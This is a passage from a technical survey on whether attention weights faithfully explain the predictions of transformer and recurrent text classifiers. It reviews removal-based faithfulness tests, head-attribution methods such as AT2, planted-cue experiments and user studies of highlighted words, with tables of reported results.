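| ExpNet | 0.398 | 0.468 | 0.473 |
| ExpNet, only weights from [CLS] | 0.397 | 0.391 | 0.484 |
| ExpNet, only weights to [CLS] | 0.269 | 0.384 | 0.503 |

ExpNet matches the annotators' choices best, but the comparison favours it. It can mark a different number of words in each text, whereas the other methods had to mark the dataset's average number in every text. For CoLA, that number was 15 tokens, which probably covers most or all of a typical sentence. This would explain why the existing methods score so similarly on CoLA and do worse than random choice. In a comparison of the rankings alone, ExpNet came first only on SST.

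The last row shows that the scores don't measure faithfulness. The last layer's weights from ordinary tokens to [CLS] can't influence the prediction, so they can't explain how this classifier reached its label. Yet on HateXplain, these weights alone predict the annotators' choices better than the full set does, so they evidently contain information about which words people find offensive.

Mihaila defends using human judgement as the target by pointing to problems with removal tests, such as the unnatural texts they produce. But a score trained on human judgement will highlight the words people expect even when the model relied on something else, such as a spurious cue.

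Mihaila's comparison also includes the method from *Better Explain Transformers by Illuminating Important Information* (2024), which passes relevance only through selected heads. Its F1 matched GAE's to three decimal places on all three datasets, so selecting heads seems to have had no effect in this implementation.

### Learning the importance of heads from ablations

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, take the training target from the model's own behaviour. Their method, AT2, estimates how much each part of a language model's input influenced the text it generated. The parts, or sources, can be tokens or whole sentences. AT2 works as follows:

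1. For each training example, remove several random sets of sources and record the probability of the original answer each time.
2. For every source and every head, calculate the attention that the source received while the model generated the answer.
3. Learn one coefficient per head so that the weighted attention predicts the effects of the removals.
4. For a new text, apply the same coefficients to its attention weights, without any removals.

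The score of source s is Σ θ_h a_h(s), where h runs over the heads in all layers, a_h(s) is the attention that s received in head h, and θ_h is that head's learned coefficient. Plain averaging would give every head the same coefficient. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use a question about the shortest field goal in a football report to show why that can fail. One head attends to the distances of the field goals, while two others attend to apparently unrelated parts of the report.

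AT2 performed about as well as methods that run many ablations for each new example, even where average attention was quite inaccurate, and it used a fraction of the compute. Using AT2 to remove unimportant context also improved the models' answers on HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset.

These experiments concern generated text, and sentiment classification adds a difficulty. AT2 would need only 144 coefficients for BERT-base, one per attention head, but each would be the same for every word. If a head attends to both "thin" and "superb", its coefficient would have to be negative for one and positive for the other to show which word supports the label. AT2 can therefore distinguish them only if different heads attend to positive and negative words.

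The target is itself flawed, because a text with missing sentences may be unlike the model's training data, and the recorded effects may partly reflect how the model responds to unusual input. Removing random sets of sources helps with redundant evidence, which leave-one-out scores can miss. But AT2 adds up a separate score for each source, so it can't represent cases where either of two sentences is enough on its own.

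### Whether the repairs vindicate attention

These results may mean that attention weights contain useful information that averaging and rollout fail to use. AT2 supports this interpretation, because attention weights are its only input for a new text. In Eggen and colleagues' experiments, plain [CLS] attention lowered the output about two to four times as much as random scores. With gradients, it matched SHAP on SST and outperformed it on IMDB, although SHAP was better at finding tokens sufficient for the prediction on IMDB.

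The other interpretation is that these methods succeed mostly because of the parts added to attention. A gradient depends on the value vectors, the feed-forward networks and the output layer, all of which the weights leave out. Ali and colleagues' results suggest this, since gradient times input usually beat GAE, and the largest improvement came from a rule for normalisation.

*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) provides indirect support from language models. Its method learns the importance of heads and feed-forward blocks by intervening on them, and ranks first on a benchmark for finding the components responsible for a behaviour. Its results differ from those of other attribution methods mainly on the feed-forward blocks, which attention weights can't show.

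In an ablation, You and colleagues compared AttnLRP with the rule that Ali and colleagues use for attention, which sends relevance only through the value vectors. The table gives the mean Pearson correlation with leave-one-out scores for fine-tuned BERT models.

| Method | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Relevance only through value vectors | 0.52 | 0.26 |

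On SST, the correlation more than doubles when the attention weights receive no relevance of their own, and most of the gain comes from the middle and later layers. On IMDB there is almost no difference. Even when relevance passes only through the value vectors, the rule still multiplies each vector by its attention weight, so the experiment tests whether words should get credit for changing the weights, not whether the weights matter.

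Leave-one-out scores are also an imperfect standard. When You et al. removed tokens in order of importance, both relevance methods separated important from unimportant tokens on IMDB much better than leave-one-out scores did.

Chefer and colleagues tested their method with parts removed or replaced, but only on image classifiers. They masked an image's pixels from most to least relevant and measured the area under the accuracy curve, where lower is better. Rollout scored 20.1 and the full 2020 method scored 17.0. The method scored 18.2 without the gradient and 17.3 with attention weights in place of the relevance scores. Adding either gradients or relevance therefore gives most of the improvement over rollout. None of these variants isolates the attention weights' own contribution, because that would require keeping the gradient and dropping the weights.

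Serrano and Smith compared ranking words by attention weight, by gradient, and by the product of the two in recurrent and simpler classifiers. In flat networks without an encoder, erasing the word with the largest product changed more decisions than erasing the top word by attention or gradient alone. The weights therefore add information that the gradient lacks, but this result doesn't justify showing the weights on their own.

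## How faithfulness tests for transformers work and what they show about attention

In a classifier with one attention layer, researchers can erase a hidden state at that layer without changing anything else. A deep transformer has no equivalent single layer, so faithfulness tests usually change the input text and measure how the output changes. The tests differ in how many words they remove, what they put in their place, and whether the model was trained on texts altered this way. How well attention performs on the tests depends a good deal on these choices.

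### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

The two most common scores come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people marked the evidence for each label. Take the highest-scoring words r in a text x, and let p be the probability of the class the model predicts for the full text:

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(r alone)

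Suppose the probability of the predicted class is 0.90 for the full text, 0.55 without the top words and 0.80 with only those words. Comprehensiveness is then 0.35 (0.90 − 0.55) and sufficiency is 0.10 (0.90 − 0.80). A good explanation has high comprehensiveness, because removing the words lowers the probability a lot, and low sufficiency, because keeping only those words lowers it very little.

An explanation can do well on one score and badly on the other. If a review contains both "awful" and "dreadful", an explanation that consists only of "awful" may score close to zero on both. That is a good result for sufficiency, because the word alone is enough for a negative label, but a bad one for comprehensiveness, because removing the word changes little while "dreadful" is still there.

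Importance scores rank all the words but don't set a cutoff for which ones belong to the explanation. DeYoung and colleagues therefore compute comprehensiveness and sufficiency for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens and average the results. The next table gives these averages as comprehensiveness / sufficiency. In FEVER, the task is to judge whether a text supports a claim. MultiRC and CoS-E contain questions with candidate answers, and e-SNLI is SNLI with marked evidence.

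| Dataset | Attention | Gradient | LIME | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.129 / 0.097 | 0.142 / 0.112 | 0.187 / 0.093 | 0.058 / 0.330 |
| FEVER | 0.037 / 0.122 | 0.059 / 0.136 | 0.212 / 0.014 | 0.034 / 0.122 |
| MultiRC | 0.036 / 0.052 | 0.077 / 0.064 | 0.213 / −0.079 | 0.029 / 0.081 |
| CoS-E | 0.080 / 0.217 | 0.124 / 0.226 | 0.223 / 0.143 | 0.072 / 0.224 |
| e-SNLI | 0.105 / 0.583 | 0.180 / 0.472 | 0.437 / 0.389 | 0.081 / 0.487 |

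On comprehensiveness, attention is clearly better than random only for film reviews. Its advantage over random is less than 0.01 on FEVER, MultiRC and CoS-E, and gradients do better than attention on all five datasets. On sufficiency, attention does slightly better than gradients on every dataset except e-SNLI, where its top words preserve the prediction less well than random words do.

LIME's lead is partly built in, because its scores also come from hiding words and recording the output.

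Attention matched the words that people had marked better than gradients or LIME did on five of the seven datasets, which is a different measure from faithfulness. For film reviews, LIME was the most faithful method by both removal scores but hardly better than random at finding the marked words. DeYoung and colleagues take this as a sign that attention can be plausible without being faithful.

These results come from a hybrid model that passes the tokens through BERT and then a BiLSTM, and combines the hidden states in one additive attention layer. The test covers only that additive layer, not the 144 heads inside BERT. The nearest equivalents for the heads of fine-tuned transformers are the earlier masking experiments by Eggen and colleagues and by Azarkhalili and Libbrecht.

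### Texts unlike the training data

A review with half its words missing is unlike the reviews in the training data. If the model's predicted probability drops, the missing words may have been important, or the model may have reacted to the oddness of the text.

In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) think the usual version of this objection is too weak. They say that for a particular trained model, the output clearly changed because someone replaced the words. Their concern is that the model never learned in training how to respond to such a text, so its response depends largely on accidents such as its random starting parameters. Readers expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data.

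Their example is a BERT model that learns to classify single words from a sentiment dictionary. Replacing the word with a mask token leaves only a mask, an input that never occurs in training. Suppose the model from one training run gives this input a positive probability of 0.9 and the model from another gives it 0.2 (invented figures). If both give "excellent" 0.95, the word's importance is 0.05 in the first model and 0.75 in the second, although both learned the same thing about it.

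How words are removed also matters. Hase and colleagues removed the same random tokens in five ways and compared the accuracy of BERT and RoBERTa models on SST and SNLI. Each method removed the same information, so lower accuracy meant that the altered text was more unfamiliar to the model. The least disruptive methods were replacing tokens with a mask token and blocking attention to them from other positions. Replacing token embeddings with zeros made BERT up to 10.5 percentage points less accurate on SST than using mask tokens. Deleting the tokens made RoBERTa up to 4.7 points less accurate than blocking attention to them.

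They address this by training the model on such texts. Each training batch also includes a copy of every text that keeps the original label but only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens, chosen at random. Accuracy on full texts fell by 0.7 points on average, while accuracy on texts with missing tokens rose by as much as 22.9 points. After this training, the way tokens were removed hardly mattered.

This training changed the faithfulness scores. LIME's comprehensiveness fell from 0.52 to 0.36 on BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions, and from 0.34 to 0.22 on FEVER, while Integrated Gradients' comprehensiveness rose from 0.34 to 0.43 on SNLI. LIME still stayed ahead of Integrated Gradients on both scores on all five datasets in the main comparison. Unnatural texts thus distort the size of the scores more than the ranking of these two methods. Hase and colleagues didn't test attention, so their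 results don't show whether its ranking would change.

They also searched directly for the subset of words with the best sufficiency. In ordinary SNLI models, the search found fragments that left the model slightly more confident than the full text did, with an average sufficiency of −0.02. After the new training, the best sufficiency it could find was 0.14. Fragments can easily push a model that hasn't learned to handle them to extreme confidence, and a search can exploit that. A very good sufficiency score in an ordinary model is therefore weak evidence that the chosen words explain the original prediction.

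### Retraining after masking

Another answer is to train a new model every time words disappear. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, adapted this idea from image classification. Their procedure is as follows:

1. Train a classifier and score the tokens in every text.
2. Mask the top 10% of tokens and train a new classifier on the masked texts.
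3. Score the remaining tokens with the new classifier, mask another 10% and train again, until no tokens remain.
4. Do the same with randomly chosen tokens and compare the two performance curves.

Step 3 is their main change to the original method, which scored the tokens only once. With a single scoring, a classifier that relied on "awful" could learn to use "dreadful" after "awful" was removed. Its accuracy would then stay the same, making a correct explanation look wrong. Scoring the tokens again makes it possible to identify "dreadful" next.

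They summarise the curves as a ratio:

(area between the random curve and the method's curve) / (area between the random curve and performance with everything masked)

A ratio of 0% means the method finds important tokens no better than chance, and a negative ratio means it does worse. The table gives averages over five training runs.

| Dataset | BiLSTM: attention | BiLSTM: gradient | BiLSTM: Integrated Gradients | RoBERTa: gradient | RoBERTa: Integrated Gradients |
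|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 16 | 8 | 38 | 26 | 33 |
| IMDB | 30 | 3 | 33 | 25 | 35 |
| Diabetes | 67 | 57 | 11 | 58 | 26 |
| Anemia | 8 | 1 | 5 | 18 | 13 |
| SNLI | 37 | 19 | −14 | 51 | 57 |
| bAbI, three facts | 78 | 73 | 26 | 34 | −28 |

This is one of the better results for attention. In the BiLSTMs, attention had a higher average than plain gradients on all eight datasets, though several of the differences are well within the margin of error. SST was the only dataset where another method clearly beat attention.

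No method did well on every model and task. Integrated Gradients was worse than random for the BiLSTM on SNLI but the best method for RoBERTa on the same dataset. Madsen and colleagues conclude that faithfulness depends on both the model and the task, so nobody can recommend one method in general.

Their test may also favour attention. Gradient methods explain the correct label, so the words they mask can reveal it. If a method masks "bad" in negative reviews because it supports the label, but leaves it in positive ones, a classifier trained on the masked reviews can learn that a visible "bad" means a positive review. Performance then goes up when it should go down. Madsen and colleagues point out that this leak can make a method look less faithful than it is, but not more. Attention weights don't depend on which label is being explained, so they probably leak less.

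The table does not show how faithful attention is in transformers. Madsen and colleagues did not score attention in RoBERTa because there is no single agreed way to combine the weights from its attention heads into one score per token.

Retraining also has a drawback, because the curve describes a series of classifiers that the same architecture can learn rather than the one that produced the heatmap. As with Wiegreffe and Pinter's word-by-word network, success is only indirect evidence that a particular model relied on the words with high attention.

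### Models that have learned to handle masks

*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) keeps the repeated scoring but drops the retraining. Fine-tuning includes masked texts, much as Hase and colleagues proposed. The test then masks the top tokens step by step, recomputing the importance scores each time. At every step, a statistical check tests whether the masked text still resembles the texts used to train the model. An importance method passes if masking its top tokens lowers performance more than masking random tokens does.

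Because the model never changes, this test can also be used on a single explanation of a single prediction. The paper also argues that scores from hiding tokens are valid only for models fine-tuned this way, which would make leave-one-out scores invalid for most classifiers now in use.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) proposes meeting the requirement during pre-training. It describes an 8-billion-parameter language model that learns to reconstruct texts in which a random share of the tokens, from none to all, is masked. The model thus learns throughout training that a mask means no information at that position. The team, at the company Guide Labs, wants explanations to refer only to interventions whose meaning the model has learned in this way. Its model comes within about 10% of the average benchmark results of similar-sized open models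 that used 2 to 16 times as much computation.

Both proposals make the test more meaningful by changing the model, so they can't improve a test of an existing classifier fine-tuned only on complete texts.

### Keeping the same amount of text

Some recent tests use the size of the scores as well as their order. They keep each token with a probability equal to its score and replace the others with zeros. A method that gives most tokens a high score therefore keeps more of the text, which can improve its result even if the scores are meaningless.

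Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, show how serious this is. With IMDB reviews and a Llama model, random scores kept 80 words on average, while attention kept 17. Random scores got a sufficiency of 0.132 and attention only 0.052. (In this version of the test, a higher sufficiency score is better.)

To compare methods fairly, Huang and Chan raise every score in a text to a power α, chosen so that the average score reaches a fixed target. For example, scores of 0.81, 0.25, 0.04 and 0.01 keep an average of 1.11 out of four tokens. With α = 0.5, the scores become 0.9, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, which keep an average of 1.7 tokens, and the ranking stays the same. They repeat the test for targets from 5% to 95% and take the area under the resulting curve.

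They applied this to Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, two language models that answer classification questions by generating the label. Few other recent tests examine attention in language models used as classifiers. The attention scores come from the last layer only. The table counts how often attention did better than two alternatives on IMDB, SST and BoolQ, with two models tested on each dataset.

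| Test | Attention beats random | Attention beats plain gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Comprehensiveness | 3 of 6 | 2 of 6 |

Controlling the amount of text therefore reverses the comparison between attention and random scores on sufficiency. Tokens with high attention preserve more of the output than randomly chosen tokens, and usually more than tokens with large gradients. Removing them changes the output less reliably. DeYoung and colleagues' much older hybrid models showed roughly the same pattern.

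The comprehensiveness figures are hard to interpret on short texts. On SST, random scores beat attention for both models, and for one model they beat all eight other methods in the study, so the test is weak evidence of how the other methods compare. Most methods did better than random only when the target was above 50%, and Huang and Chan aren't sure whether this is because the models need context or because the methods rank the top words badly.

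The test also shares the problem of unnatural texts, as Huang and Chan acknowledge. It replaces embeddings with zeros, the method that Hase and colleagues found especially disruptive for BERT on SST. The model also recomputes its attention after each change, so hiding a token both removes its content and shifts attention to other tokens, and either effect can change the output. A second version of the test separates the two effects by holding the original attention fixed.

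### Whether the top word supports the label

A removal score averaged over many words can hide that the word marked as most important in the heatmap counted against the label. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, by Liu, Li and colleagues, tests for this error. The test removes the token whose score is largest in absolute value and records whether the probability of the predicted class goes down or up. The explanation fails on that text if a token with a positive score had lowered the probability, or if one with a negative score had raised it.

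Attention weights are never negative, so attention fails the test whenever removing the top-ranked token makes the model more confident. In the earlier review "plot thin acting superb", it fails because it ranks "thin" first, while attention times gradient passes because it ranks "superb" first.

The next table gives the percentage of failures. The first column averages over LSTM and convolutional classifiers with one attention layer, plus two models that answer questions about images. The second covers two transformers that answer questions about images. Liu and colleagues averaged over three ways of removing a token.

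| Score | Models with one attention layer | Transformers for image questions |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 43 | 47 |
| Raw attention | 31 | 45 |
| Attention rollout | – | 43 |
| Gradient × input | 12 | 50 |
| Integrated Gradients | 10 | 42 |
| Attention × gradient | 7 | 29 |
| GAE | – | 21 |

In the transformers, raw attention is hardly better than random at finding a token that supports the answer. Yet it does reasonably well on the usual scores for the same models. Its comprehensiveness was 0.14, compared with 0.03 for random scores and 0.12 for Integrated Gradients. Comprehensiveness alone therefore doesn't reveal the problem with the sign, which is whether a token supports the answer or counts against it. These transformers handle images as well as text, so a sentiment classifier based on BERT may not have the same failure rate.

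Explanation methods seem to do worse on deeper models. When Liu and colleagues added nonlinear layers to their text classifiers, almost every method failed more often on Yelp and SST.

They blame attention's failures mainly on its lack of negative scores, and one of their experiments partly supports this. They multiplied the weights by the full gradient, by its sign alone, or by its size alone. These are the failure rates in percent:

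| Score | Yelp | AG News |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 31 | 28 |
| Attention × sign of gradient | 16 | 18 |
| Attention × size of gradient | 15 | 7 |
| Attention × gradient | 2 | 3 |

Adding the sign alone reduces the failures, but adding the size alone helps at least as much, even though the scores are still never negative. The tokens with the largest effects usually support the predicted class, since that class scored highest. So raw attention fails here both because it can't mark a word as opposing the label and because it often ranks the wrong word first.

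The very low rates for attention times gradient are less surprising given how the test works. One of its three ways to remove a token is to set the token's attention weight to zero, and in a model with one attention layer, the gradient with respect to that weight nearly determines which way the output will move. The test also counts a drop of 0.001 in the probability the same as a drop of 0.4.

### Cues planted in the data

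With all these tests, researchers have to infer what the model relied on. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) built datasets that let them know this beforehand. For text, they gave each of 12,000 beer reviews a random label, so that nothing in the original review could predict it. Then they changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. A model can do better than guessing only by using the articles.

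Randomising the labels is essential. If Zhou and colleagues had added a cue but kept the reviews' true labels, a model could have relied on words like "delicious" instead, and a heatmap that didn't highlight the cue would then have been right.

The BiLSTM classifier labelled more than 97% of the altered reviews correctly. The articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention. Over 11 training runs, their average share of the attention was 10.3%. A developer using this heatmap to find out what the model had learned would have no reason to suspect the articles.

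In a second experiment, only the articles in one half of each review depended on the label. The other half had a randomly chosen article throughout. When the informative articles came first, they received 15.9% of the attention on average, but the standard deviation over the runs was 25.7 points. One run gave them all its attention and others gave them hardly any. When they came second, they received 12.0%. The uninformative articles in the same reviews must have received 12.6%, since the other words received 75.4%. The attention weights therefore did not distinguish informative articles from uninformative ones.

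The result is conclusive about words but less so about hidden states. A BiLSTM mixes information between positions, so the weights may still correctly show which hidden states the model used. Zhou and colleagues didn't test the remedies that tie hidden states to their words, but they tested classifiers that first select some words and then classify the text using only those. On the simpler dataset, nearly all of these classifiers selected the articles almost perfectly, which shows that a method could find the cue.

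Madsen and colleagues consider planted cues the most valid of the earlier tests, but they warn that a model may behave very differently on texts with an artificial cue than on ordinary ones. There is little reason to trust a method with subtle cues if it misses one this simple, but even a method that finds the planted cue might fail on natural reviews. The text experiments of Zhou and colleagues used only recurrent classifiers and selection models, so they did not cover transformers.

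### Shifting attention and watching the model

A more direct experiment is to change the attention itself. In July 2026, Dangal and Shakya raised attention to common words and punctuation in four language models, which are not classifiers. Two of the models, GPT-2 and LLaMA-3.2-1B, stayed about the same.

OPT-1.3B improved by 1.6 percentage points on average at distances of 10 to 30 tokens and got 0.3 points worse at 40 to 90, for a net effect of about zero. LLaMA-3.2-3B got worse by up to 5 points, but this result is preliminary because it comes from only two random seeds. Dangal and Shakya conclude that attention reflects the computation but does not control it.

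The evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion. They confirmed only at a distance of five tokens that attention had moved, while many of the null results concern much longer distances. It is also unclear what outcome they measured. They report a change in "degradation", which they define as the loss of attention over distance, and they don't define a separate measure of the model's predictions in their account of the experiment.

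A second experiment tests whether models whose attention declines faster with distance are also worse at retrieving facts. Each text contains four invented names, and the model has to rank the correct one above the other three. Random ranking would succeed in about 25% of trials.

| Model | Attention lost between 5 and 80 tokens (%) | Right name ranked first at 80 tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92 | 10 |
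| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 90 | 58.5 |
| OPT-1.3B | 82 | 84 |

OPT keeps more attention than LLaMA and retrieves better, which is what one would expect if losing attention hurt retrieval, though Dangal and Shakya say the difference goes against that prediction. A comparison of three models of different sizes proves little either way. Their view is better supported by the finding that both larger models retrieved names *more* reliably as the distance grew and attention fell. But the longer texts also put more space between the competing facts, which could explain the improvement.

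### Attention's standing in each test

Some of these tests concern transformer classifiers, and others recurrent models, image questions or language modelling. The table lists them separately and includes the two earlier masking experiments on fine-tuned transformers.

| Test | Model | Task | Attention's standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness (DeYoung and colleagues) | BERT and BiLSTM with one added attention layer | Five text datasets | Slightly above random, below gradients and LIME |
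| Sufficiency (same study) | Same | Same | Above gradients on four datasets, below random on e-SNLI |
| Masking the top tokens (Eggen and colleagues) | Fine-tuned BERT | Sentiment, news topics | Well above random, below the same weights with gradients |
| Masking the top tokens (Azarkhalili and Libbrecht) | Transformer classifiers | Sentiment, news topics | Below Integrated Gradients |
| Masking and retraining (Madsen and colleagues) | BiLSTM | Eight datasets | Average above plain gradients on all eight; clearly beaten on SST |
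| Fixed amount of text (Huang and Chan) | Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B | Sentiment, yes-or-no questions | Above random on sufficiency, mixed on comprehensiveness |
| Sign of the top token's effect (Liu and colleagues) | LSTM and convolutional classifiers | Reviews, news topics | Wrong in about 30% of texts; 2% to 3% with gradients |
| Sign of the top token's effect (same study) | Two transformers | Questions about images | Close to random |
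| Planted cue (Zhou and colleagues) | BiLSTM | Altered beer reviews | Barely above the cue's share of the words |
| Shifted attention (Dangal and Shakya) | GPT-2, OPT, LLaMA | Next-word prediction, not classification | No consistent effect |

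## What readers learn from highlighted words, and which sense of explanation is in dispute

Faithfulness tests check whether a heatmap describes the model. Many people instead want help from heatmaps with tasks such as sorting articles or deciding whether a review is genuine. Highlights can help without being faithful, as in Jacovi and Goldberg's imagined system that highlights punctuation whenever its prediction is wrong. A faithful heatmap can also fail to help if readers misinterpret the shading. Testing whether highlights help requires experiments with people.

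### Medical experts and highlighted abstracts

In *User Perception of Attention Visualizations*, Carvallo, Parra and colleagues (2025) tested attention highlights on work that doctors do. Five medical experts each sorted 200 research articles by study type, such as systematic review or randomised trial, on Epistemonikos, a platform for medical evidence. The experts could see the type predicted by XLNet, a transformer classifier with an average F1 of 0.97, and its probability. The word scores behind the highlights were the last layer's attention weights, averaged over the heads.

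The abstract appeared as plain text or in one of three highlighted forms. Words with more attention had a darker background, darker letters or a longer bar underneath. After each article, the experts rated how helpful the highlighted words were, from 1 to 5.

The ratings were low, and lowest with bars. For systematic reviews, the mean was 2.58 with background colour and 1.75 with bars. For randomised trials, it was 2.34 with darker letters and 1.62 with bars. Ratings of the predicted probability averaged above 4 for every type of article, whichever visualisation was used.

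On a standard workload questionnaire, the experts reported less mental demand with background colour than with plain text (37 against 46), but they rated their performance highest and their frustration lowest with plain text. There were only five experts, and the standard deviations for these scores are 16 to 29 points, so the differences could easily be due to chance.

Carvallo and colleagues measured how helpful the experts found the highlights, not how fast or accurately they worked. An expert who rated the highlights 2 out of 5 may still have saved time. The study also didn't test highlights from another method, so the low ratings could reflect a dislike of attention weights, of this way of combining them, or of highlighting in general. The classifier was also nearly always right, so the experts had little reason to study the highlighted words.

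### Judging fake reviews with a model's help

Highlights can help more when people find the task hard. In *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, Lai, Liu and Tan (2020) asked people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones written by people who had only imagined their stay. BERT classified 90.9% of the test reviews correctly, and a simple linear classifier 86.3%. People reached about 60% after a short tutorial, and more than 70% when they also had live help from the linear classifier.

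For BERT, Lai and colleagues compared two ways of choosing which ten words to highlight in each review. One used the last layer's attention from the first token, averaged over the heads, and the other used LIME. People judged the reviews more accurately with LIME's highlights. They also did better with tutorials and explanations from the linear classifier than with those from BERT, even though BERT was more accurate.

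LIME highlighted words in green if they pointed to a genuine review and in red if they pointed to a fake one. Attention weights have no sign, so their highlights were all one colour. Readers could often guess BERT's answer from the dominant colour of LIME's highlights, and BERT was right nine times out of ten. The experiment therefore shows that attention was the less useful aid, but not that it picked worse words.

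### Which highlights people prefer

Strout, Zhang and Mooney (2019), in *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?*, asked people to compare highlights directly. They trained two convolutional classifiers on film reviews. Both classifiers take a weighted sum of sentence vectors, but one learned its attention weights in the ordinary way, while the other used supervised attention, learning to give large weights to sentences that people had marked as reasons for the label.

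Crowdworkers saw two copies of a review with its label, each with three sentences highlighted, and chose the copy whose highlights better supported the label. The table gives the results for 166 reviews that both models classified correctly.

| Comparison | First preferred (%) | Second preferred (%) | Equal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention against random sentences | 57 | 16 | 27 |
| Supervised against ordinary attention | 43 | 20 | 36 |

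*The elephant in the interpretability room*, by Bastings and Filippova, cites this study as evidence that supervised attention helps people finish a task faster, but the experiment recorded people's preferences, not how long they took. Also, someone who already knows the label can choose the more supportive sentences without learning anything about the model.

In reviews that both models got wrong, Strout and colleagues noticed that supervised attention tended to highlight sentences supporting the wrong label, while ordinary attention more often highlighted sentences supporting the right one. They had too few such reviews to draw a conclusion. If the pattern is real, the highlights people prefer could be worse for catching a model's mistakes.

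### Predicting what the model will do

A reader who has learned how a model works should be able to predict its output on new texts. Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021), in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, tested this ability with the same kind of hotel reviews. Participants guessed a classifier's output, then edited the review to lower its confidence. They practised on 20 reviews with highlights, then took a test on 10 reviews without them.

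Neither LIME nor Integrated Gradients clearly improved people's ability to guess BERT's predictions or to lower its confidence by editing the text. Information about BERT's general behavior did help with the editing. Arora and colleagues trained a linear model to imitate BERT and showed participants the words with the largest coefficients.

They didn't test attention, but an attention heatmap also covers one text at a time, so it may have the same limitation. They mention a study by Treviso and Martins in which people successfully predicted a model's output from attention-based explanations alone. That test is easier, because a reader who sees only "awful" and "boring" can guess the label without knowing anything about the model.

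### How readers interpret the shading

All these uses depend on people reading a heatmap as intended. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) tested whether they do in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* by shading words at random. Fifty crowdworkers each saw 150 sentences from online reviews and rated, from 1 to 7, how important one word in each sentence had been to the model. Because the shading was random, any consistent effect of the word itself on the ratings had to come from the reader.

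The shade had by far the largest effect on ratings, but they also rose with word length up to about eight letters, probably because a longer word has a larger coloured area. Words in longer sentences got lower ratings. Strongly positive or negative words got higher ratings than their shade warranted, which suggests that people mixed in their own view of what mattered. One participant gave a shaded full stop a 3 because it was unclear why a full stop would be important.

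That reaction matters especially for attention, because an ordinary LSTM can put a lot of attention on punctuation, as Mohankumar and colleagues found with Yelp reviews. A reader who discounts shaded punctuation ignores the part of the heatmap that shows something unexpected about the model.

The effect of word length appeared again in a German study with 25 people and in a second English study, which used Integrated Gradients instead of random scores. The effect of positive and negative words is less certain, because it didn't recur in the second English study and the German study didn't test it. None of the three studies used attention weights, but readers see the same kind of highlighting whichever method produces the scores.

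Schuff and colleagues also tried bars, which removed the misreading caused by word length but not most of the others. Carvallo and colleagues' experts, however, found bars the least helpful display. The results don't strictly conflict, because Schuff and colleagues' bars had a fixed scale and their own space apart from the text, whereas the experts saw bars of varying length directly under the words. Still, a designer can't assume that the display people like is the one they read correctly.

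In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) found that the marking of neighbouring words also changed how important people thought a word was. They question whether explanations should continue to show importance word by word.

### Words that people mark and words that models attend to

Other research compares attention directly with human judgement. In 2020, Sen and colleagues asked people to highlight the words that mattered for classifying a text. According to Bibal and colleagues, the annotators agreed with each other about 70% of the time, and the attention weights of bidirectional recurrent models matched their choices fairly well. The match was best for words the annotators agreed on.

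Eye-movement data give a similar result. *Does Attention Mechanism Possess the Feature of Human Reading?* (2022) compared attention in sentiment classification with recordings of people reading. With a four-word window, the words that attention and readers focused on overlapped by about 50% on one dataset and 40% on another, more than attention overlapped with a random selection. But people may look longer at a word because it is rare or hard to read, so eye movements don't directly show which words readers would give as reasons.

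A model can also perform well without its attention closely matching that of human readers. *Interpreting Attention Models with Human Visual Attention in Machine Reading Comprehension* (2020) found that LSTM and convolutional models performed better when their attention was more like that of human readers, but this didn't hold for XLNet, which performed best.

A heatmap's agreement with people would be evidence of faithfulness only if the model relied on the same words as people do, and the heatmap is supposed to show whether it does. In the hotel reviews, the word "Chicago" is strongly associated with fake reviews, because people who imagine a stay tend to name the city instead of specific places. Few annotators would mark it as a sign of deception. If a classifier relies on "Chicago", a faithful heatmap has to highlight it and will therefore agree less with people.

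The opposite error, a heatmap that looks right but is wrong about the model, is more dangerous. In Zhou and colleagues' altered beer reviews, only articles such as "the" could predict the label, so a heatmap that highlighted "delicious" would have misled readers. Pruthi and colleagues found in 2020 that attention can be low on words a model relies on, and that readers then misjudge the model.

### Plausible accounts and responsible words

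Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that whether attention is explanation depends on whether one wants a plausible account, a faithful one or both. They cite researchers who define an explanation as a believable reconstruction of a decision, like the stories people tell to justify their past actions, which may not match what happened in their brains. By this definition, several different heatmaps can explain the same prediction, so the alternative weights that Jain and Wallace found don't count against attention as an explanation. The heatmap only has to convince people, and neither pair of researchers tested whether it does.

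Jain and Wallace use a stricter sense of explanation, in which an explanation must identify the words *responsible* for the output. Wiegreffe and Pinter agree that, in this sense, if a model could produce the same prediction with very different weights, the weights don't show how it gets from input to output. They object to how Jain and Wallace found the alternative weights. The two sides therefore disagree less about the meaning of "explanation" than the titles of their papers suggest.

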